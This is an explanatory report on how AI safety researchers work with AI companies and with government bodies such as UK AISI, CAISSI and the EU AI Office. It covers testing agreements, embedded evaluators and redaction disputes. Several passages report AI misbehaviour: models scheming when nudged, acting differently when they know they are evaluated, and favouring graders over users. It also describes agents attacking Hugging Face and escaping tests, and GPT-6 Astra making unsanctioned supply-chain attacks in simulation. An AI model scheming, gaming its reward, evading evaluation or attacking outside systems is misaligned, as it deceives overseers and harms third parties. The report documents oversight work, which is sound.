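# How AI Safety Researchers Work with Governments and with AI Companies

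## Who is involved and how the relationship began

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. These harms range from an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon to a system escaping the control of the people running it. Their research has an effect only if the companies that build AI systems, or governments, act on it. Researchers worked with companies first. Until 2023, governments employed almost nobody to work on AI safety, and the public bodies that now do so were all created after ChatGPT's release.

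### The researchers

Some AI safety researchers do technical work. Those who specialise in evaluations test what a model can do, for instance whether it gives a novice useful help with a pathogen. Others work on interpretability, which means studying what happens inside a model's network, or on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intended. Researchers in a newer branch, AI control, design safeguards that are meant to work even if alignment fails. Policy researchers study laws, technical standards, international agreements and the rules companies set for themselves.

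Technical and policy work overlap. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford who spent most of 2024 at the US AI Safety Institute, prefers the word "governance" because it covers both law and the standards a profession develops for itself. In his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he gave the example of digital watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated material. A legislature can easily require watermarks, but legislators cannot write the technical standard needed to enforce that law. Much of what safety researchers offer governments is this kind of technical knowledge.

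Many people entering the field are young. The largest training programme is MATS, a research fellowship of about twelve weeks that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Its head, Ryan Kidd, said in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that the median fellow is 27, about 15% already hold a doctorate and about 20% don't yet have a bachelor's degree.

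AI safety researchers work for four main kinds of employer. The AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own safety teams, which can study models before release. Nonprofits include METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which does policy research. Universities have groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments are the newest employers, and the best known of their groups is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Small commercial firms that sell testing or interpretability tools don't fit well into any of these categories.

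People also move between organizations. Paul Christiano, who had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024.

### The companies

The companies that matter most here are the few that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They decide what to train, who may examine a model before its release and whether to release it. Most AI safety researchers study these companies, and some work for them.

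### The parts of government

"Government" covers several bodies with different powers, and a researcher who has the ear of one may be unknown to the rest.

Legislatures, such as the US Congress or the European Parliament, pass laws and question witnesses. Ministries make policy and control budgets. Regulators enforce existing rules. Security agencies, meaning the intelligence services and the military, buy and use AI models themselves, and they have secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that outside researchers lack. Government institutes test and study advanced AI, whether or not they have enforcement powers.

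UK AISI belongs to the last group. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no power to block a model. Its American counterpart is part of the Department of Commerce. According to Reich, the American institute's job was to inform the policymakers who might issue rules, and it issued none itself. Unlike these two institutes, the EU AI Office is also a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models.

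These bodies can take conflicting positions. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, April 2026) described one case. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model the company had released to only about 40 organisations because it was so capable at hacking.

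### How many researchers there are

There is no reliable count of AI safety researchers by type of employer. The available estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

The most detailed estimate of how many people work on AI safety is a public tally from September 2025. Its total was about 1,100 full-time equivalents (part-time work added up into full-time posts), with about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. Its compiler had estimated a total of 400 in 2022. For the 2025 tally, the compiler looked for AI safety organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety.

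The tally lists posts by organisation, but they can also be grouped by type of employer. About 110 posts were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Another 135 or so were at UK AISI, the EU AI Office and the American institute, and about 180 were at university groups. The remaining posts, well over half of the total, were nearly all at nonprofits and smaller firms.

These numbers are weak evidence that governments employed more safety researchers than the leading companies did. The list of policy staff omitted Anthropic, and the 50 posts at the EU AI Office presumably included officials who administer a law and do no research. Readers who knew particular organisations also disputed the figures. One at the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical researchers there, not the 10 in the tally, and one at a Cambridge centre credited with 25 thought that perhaps a quarter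 of its work was relevant. The method also misses people who work on safety at organisations that do not describe themselves as safety organisations, which is common in universities.

Such counts also go out of date quickly. In the January interview, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year. A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships that year, more than the whole field in the 2025 tally, although many of them will not find a job in it. In an undated online comment, Kidd estimated the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. He gave no method, but he sees more of the job market than most people do.

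MATS, a training programme, reported in its call for summer 2026 applicants that it had trained 446 fellows, that about 80% of its alumni now worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded a start-up in the field. It did not break down the 80% by employer. An earlier call named some employers, but gave only a combined figure of more than 200 alumni for a list that included Anthropic, OpenAI, UK AISI and several nonprofits.

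MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. The results, which MATS (2026) published in a review of its own admissions, do not supply the missing breakdown. Among the 18 respondents from the latest cohort, 94% are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier company, so the categories must overlap heavily. The survey recorded government jobs, but the published table has no column for them. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

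*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a wider study by Christopher Clay, covered 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS and several that train people for policy work. It found that around 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them in the nonprofit sector. Asked about the companies, Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, had gone to frontier developers in roles outside the safety teams. He gave no figure for safety teams or government. Clay extracted the data partly with AI tools, judged by eye who counted as working in safety, and calls the results directional. The sample also leaves out alumni who do not mention their fellowship on LinkedIn.

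The tally and Clay's study both found, by different methods, that nonprofits employ the largest share of the field, so this finding holds despite these weaknesses. Whether companies or governments employ more researchers is unknown. Most researchers therefore work for neither companies nor governments, the two parties that can act on their results, and have to reach one or the other from outside. To do so they need a channel, which is a regular way to get research or advice to someone who can use it. Jobs, testing agreements and briefings are all channels.

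### How governments came in

AI safety research began outside government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, was founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in the mid-2010s and Anthropic in 2021. The number of technical researchers grew slowly until about 2020 and much faster afterwards. The 2025 tally includes organisations founded as early as 2000, but no government body founded before 2023.

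In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. It later became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which says it was created because technical expertise about AI was needed "in the heart of government".

The Biden administration negotiated voluntary commitments, not backed by any law, with the leading AI developers. Seven companies signed in July 2023 and eight more in September. According to Reich, the companies agreed to give the government access to their newest models for testing before public release. The tests were to focus on dangers to national security: biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can copy themselves without human help.

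Reich took no part in the negotiations, but he doubts that they were hard, because the arrangement suited the companies. They knew that their models could be misused. If a public body had tested a model, they could say that they were not just evaluating themselves, and they might be better protected from liability if something went wrong. Once he worked at the institute, Reich feared that the public would take its tests as proof that a whole model was safe, when they covered only a few specific risks. To his knowledge, no company had withdrawn from the arrangement by March 2025, two months into the Trump administration.

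Promises of this sort have lasted. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and called voluntary company commitments the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems, but judged their design the weakest of the six. The first claim is too strong for Europe, where the AI Act had already placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models.

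The third event was an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British government used it to launch the AI Safety Institute, which took over from the taskforce. Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would also create an institute, to design and run the tests that the voluntary commitments had made possible. The US institute started small, with Elizabeth Kelly coming from the White House to direct it in February 2024 and the first group of specialists arriving in April. Congress never gave it a legal basis or a budget of its own. In November 2024 it hosted the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had ten founding members, in San Francisco.

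The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in January 2024, before the AI Act was adopted, so that a body would be in place to enforce it.

The British and American institutes have since changed their names, the American one twice. The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names for political reasons, which a later section covers.

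| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | The UK announces the taskforce that becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| July and September 2023 | Fifteen companies sign voluntary commitments with the White House |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; the UK launches its AI Safety Institute and the US announces its own |
| January 2024 | The European Commission sets up the EU AI Office |
| February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
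| June 2025 | The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 2026, after April | CAISI becomes CAISSI |

A researcher with a worrying result about a new model can now take it to public bodies, which was hardly possible at the start of 2023. Assumptions about where serious safety work happens have changed more slowly. When Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute in December 2023, he believed he was largely giving up technical safety research, most of which seemed to him to fit better inside a company. He recalls this view in *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave the institute in 2026, and calls it "a bad take". Many others in the field would still defend it. Why did companies become the usual partner of AI safety researchers, and what would have to change for governments to take up more of that role?

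## How safety researchers work with AI companies

Outsiders usually need permission from the company that trained a frontier model to study it before its release. Companies also hold the training records and computing power that large experiments require, which largely explains why researchers turned to them first. A company may provide access by hiring the researcher, letting an outside group test a model, bringing assessors into its offices, donating the use of its models or writing a paper with outsiders. Access varies greatly between these arrangements, and the company nearly always keeps some control over what the researcher publishes.

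### Jobs on company safety teams

Safety researchers employed by an AI company have the closest access to its models. They can run experiments on unreleased models using the company's computers, read training records, and ask the engineers who built a model why it behaves as it does. The company gets research it can apply immediately and warnings about problems while they are still easy to fix.

Safety staff also criticise their employer's claims. Anthropic wrote a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly sabotage the work people gave it, and the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report separately. Anthropic then shared a draft of that review with METR, an outside organisation that was checking the same report. Company leaders make the decisions about a release, with advice from such teams.

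The employer also decides what its staff may publish. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cited a WIRED report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, including the data scientist Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR. The dispute was about economics, so it is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI treats its safety researchers.

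### Tests by outside groups

OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The outside teams use their own methods to test a particular ability or risk. For GPT-5, the subjects included completing long tasks without human help, planning laboratory work, offensive hacking, and scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developers.

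OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside groups it had worked with when it answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. It had also worked with the British and American government institutes, whose testing agreements the next section covers. For its o3 model, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints, which are versions saved before a model is finished, and the final candidates for release. OpenAI said outside assessment gave it an extra layer of validation for key risks. It reports some of the results in its system cards, which are documents companies publish alongside new models.

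These arrangements do not always involve a fee. METR, for example, runs on donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Companies have given it access to models and free tokens (the units they use to bill for model use), which it uses for its evaluations and other research. METR therefore doesn't need the companies' money, but it can't do this work without access to their models.

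Testers get access partly by agreeing to keep information secret. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies have some reason to insist on secrecy, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

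Outside testers can also have little time to test a model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's complaint that it had less time to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini, both released by OpenAI in 2025, than it had for an earlier model, o1. METR thought more effort would probably have drawn better performance out of the models. A hurried test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to find one that isn't there. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

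The company may also ask a tester to remove material before publication. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said none of these cuts affected the conclusions. Readers can't check that for themselves, but they know from his list what kind of material is missing.

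### Reviews of a company's own risk reports

Tests before release provide little information about how a company uses its models internally, which it may do for months before the public has access. In 2025, METR began reviewing the reports in which companies assess their own risks.

To review Anthropic's first such report, on sabotage, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It also saw drafts with and without redactions. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as the two sides exchanged comments. For the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen further questions.

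METR then extended the method to several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and explained how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It plans to repeat the exercise at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release something. Companies that join get a detailed outside assessment of their weaknesses, much of which they can keep private.

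### Joint papers

In a joint paper, company staff and outsiders study a problem together. Such a collaboration can grow out of an earlier experiment. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which specialises in scheming and other forms of deception, tested six frontier models. It found that several were capable of scheming when strongly nudged to pursue a goal, according to its *Scheming research* page. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI jointly tested a training method intended to prevent scheming.

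Two more joint projects followed. One found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen, which makes safety tests harder to interpret. The other examined reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good answers. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour what they thought the grader wanted over what users, or even OpenAI's leadership, had asked for. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes all three projects.

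Apollo gained access to models at different stages of training, which it could not have had otherwise, and OpenAI gained specialists in a problem it needed to solve. The findings were unflattering to OpenAI, which shows that a company will sometimes help publish unwelcome results about its own methods. By July 2026, Apollo was testing GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage before its release, for the model's system card. These tests do not show whether OpenAI used the joint paper's training method in any released model.

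### Assessors inside the company

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and invited outsiders into their offices. Pressure for this had grown over the summer, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reports of other agents acting outside their instructions kept appearing. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators.

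According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), an evaluator embedded in an AI company can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff. The evaluator could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents to the public. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or settled how to fund them.

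The first team to get this access came from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explained that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine that information and report their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be expert in testing frontier models and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess.

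Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors. The Ukrainian report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood with Employee-Level Access* (Sizov, 2026) adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. The company compared the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks.

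OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, each with a separate assignment:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within the agreed access it sets its own priorities.
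- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, is studying what happens inside models during training.

Goodfire's role is the least like an inspection. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

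Apollo Research and Transluce each published the terms they had agreed with OpenAI. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four questions about whether models subvert controls | Internal alignment tests, with access to a handful of models |
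| Veto | None | None over unfavourable findings, but claims based on talks with staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Transluce has editorial control, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within narrow categories set in advance, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
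| Delay | None reported | OpenAI's protocols provide for a disclosure period before publication | The same, and OpenAI sees the report in advance |
| Right to explain limits | METR can say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI declined |
| Source | EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026); Sizov | Mowshowitz; OpenAI | Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*; OpenAI |

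Anthropic can redact information such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. OpenAI's disclosure period follows from principles it published in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix what assessors found before they made it public. Security researchers often give software companies time to fix flaws before disclosing them. A delay may be harder to justify if the flaw is in an AI model already in wide use.

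The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a heavy restriction because a company's most capable model is often unreleased. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will read only about released models. Transluce wrote that its position was "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it pays for the computing and had to approve each member of the team.

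Others objected that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo's team has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. The approved list is a particular problem for finding misconduct, since an employee with something to report may not be on it.

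OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but he agreed that the programme fell short of the promise.

### From a staff survey to an outside measurement

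The best-documented case of a company changing its practice after outside criticism concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. If models do most of the work of building their successors, AI capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test them.

Anthropic addressed the risks from automated R&D in its February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its judgment that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

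The public version of Anthropic's next report, in August, stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

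In the autumn Anthropic let METR examine internal data and documents and make its own assessment, which appeared on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings.

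Over nine months, the public evidence on this question went from a small survey of employees to a measurement by outsiders. METR's criticism came before the change but didn't necessarily cause it. Amodei's September commitment and the summer's incidents with AI agents would also explain why Anthropic gave outsiders access.

The public still can't check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

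A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the redacted material. White called it highly commercially sensitive and wrote that it could accelerate other AI developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White added. The reason is partly about safety, since faster competitors would make the race between companies more dangerous, and partly about Anthropic's business. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell how much of the material had to be redacted for either purpose.

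### Withdrawn access and commercial pressure

All of these arrangements depend on the company's continued consent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also questioned METR's independence, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He wrote that an accountant with ties that close would usually have to withdraw from an audit.

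He was writing a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The company's promise not to veto publication and METR's reliance on donations each address part of his criticism. His point about revocation still holds, because METR's team works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't send away examiners who are there by law. A later section covers laws that would require such audits.

The clearest cases of researchers losing access involve employees. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on one, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, relying on a person with knowledge of the matter, but could not establish what the two had leaked. Their report therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI was protecting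 ordinary trade secrets or punishing people who had raised concerns.

Companies can also rearrange their safety teams at will. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but disagree on whether a Preparedness team still existed after that. Outsiders can't tell from either account whether the assessments got better or worse.

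Safety work can conflict with a company's commercial plans. According to the American radio station KFGO, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI fired a top safety executive after she opposed the planned release of erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

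## How government institutes test models and inform decisions

A government institute that wants to test an unreleased model usually needs the company's permission, as METR does. In Britain and the United States, testing depends on agreements that companies can refuse. In the European Union, officials can demand information about a frontier model and access to it, and can fine a company that doesn't comply, but they have had these powers only since August 2026.

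Most institutes work in a similar order. They get access to a model, design and run their tests, share the results with the company and other parts of government, and publish some of them.

### Getting access

The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Reich, who worked there at the time, recalled that the agreements set out how the institute would get access to a model and when it would share information about the tests. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the institute later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

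On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its parent agency, NIST, announced them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research, and they allow testing in classified settings.

UK AISI also needs companies' consent to test their closed models. Its website tells job applicants that it has "priority access to top models", and it recently signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. It needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

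In September 2026 UK AISI lost some of its access because of the US government. Early that month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Politico then revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them.

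The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic and OpenAI had just launched three more models on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

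The White House reversed the ban within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the reversal on 12 October, citing the Telegraph. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change. Lobbying was his main option because no British law entitled the institute to see the models.

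The American arrangements are less voluntary than they look on paper. A company deciding whether to refuse a voluntary test has to consider what else the same government might do. In August the White House completed a framework for testing how well models can hack, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described as voluntary. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that the text was still unreleased a month later, so outsiders could not see what companies had been asked to do. In October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Stan also relayed a Bloomberg report that the government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

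### Designing and running the tests

Reich remembers company safety testing in 2024 as improvised. Each company made up its own exercises and called them red teaming, a term for attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The American institute wanted tests that other people could repeat and compare.

The kind of test depends on how well people understand a risk. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives two examples. AI companies agree on many details of how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have safeguards against it, so UK AISI tries to break those safeguards. People disagree far more about whether and how an AI system could escape human control. When the institute began its research on AI control, no company had defences against such an escape, so the researchers had to simulate defences before they could attack them.

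The American institute sometimes builds tests with private firms. In February 2025 it signed a research agreement with Scale AI, which makes evaluations for companies and governments. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected questions about procedures that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions stay private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

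Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best got about two thirds right. Scale's researchers were more surprised that models usually answered a question even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Scale says it could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. It would presumably be paid for them, but they could also help an institute with a small staff cover more risks.

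Institutes often test a model with its safeguards reduced or removed to find out what it can do without them. Only the company can supply such a version of a closed model. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, UK AISI tested it with the filters that block hacking turned off. The institute wanted to know whether the model, when asked only to complete a hacking exercise, would attack real outside targets, as other models had done that summer.

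The institute used a second AI model to simulate the whole exercise, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real computer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Some were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. The public version has its filters on, so these rates don't show how often it would attempt such attacks in ordinary use.

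Governments also have difficulty testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. According to Rost, even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and training logs doesn't solve the problem. If Rost is right, legal powers to demand more access wouldn't solve it either.

### Who gets the results

The company decides what to do about the results. Neither the American nor the British institute can order a company to change a model or delay its release. NIST describes the aim of CAISI's agreements as "voluntary product improvements".

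Other parts of government also learn the results. In the United States, specialists from several agencies can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security. UK AISI briefs policymakers and shares findings with allied governments. Irving recalls "lots of access to very senior government decision makers", which an outside researcher would rarely have.

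The institutes publish only some of their evaluations. UK AISI has published detailed reports on several models, some of which appear below. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but NIST announced only the total. A later section covers the halt to the American institute's publications.

### Three designs compared

The three public bodies differ most in what they can do when a company refuses.

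| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Research and testing | Testing and standards | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Access to models | The company agrees | The company agrees, usually in a signed agreement | The office can demand it |
| If the company refuses | The institute has no remedy | The institute has no remedy of its own | The Commission can fine the company |
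| Fixing a problem | The company decides | The company decides | The office can require a fix |
| Keeping a model off the market | No power | No power | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), a guide for job applicants, explains the order in which the office can use its powers. It starts by asking a company for documents and test results. If these are inadequate, it can open a formal dialogue about the company's internal tests and safeguards. If the answers still fall short, it can evaluate the model itself, either to check that the company is obeying the law or to investigate a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the office an alert, which gives outside researchers a formal channel that Britain and the United States lack.

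The office gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Three weeks later, on 24 August, the office used the mildest of these powers when it sent out its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in these matters, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office also asked developers of the most capable models about their additional duties. According to the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, the requests went to more than 30 developers, and a misleading answer could itself lead to a fine (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

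The office then turned to the incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, which the office had found insufficient.

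That exchange shows the practical value of legal powers. The EU AI Office can legally demand information from a company, while UK AISI can only ask again if a company gives it too little. In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

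In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), however, legal experts question whether the powers cover incidents like these. The AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, but the agents had escaped from the companies' own tests.

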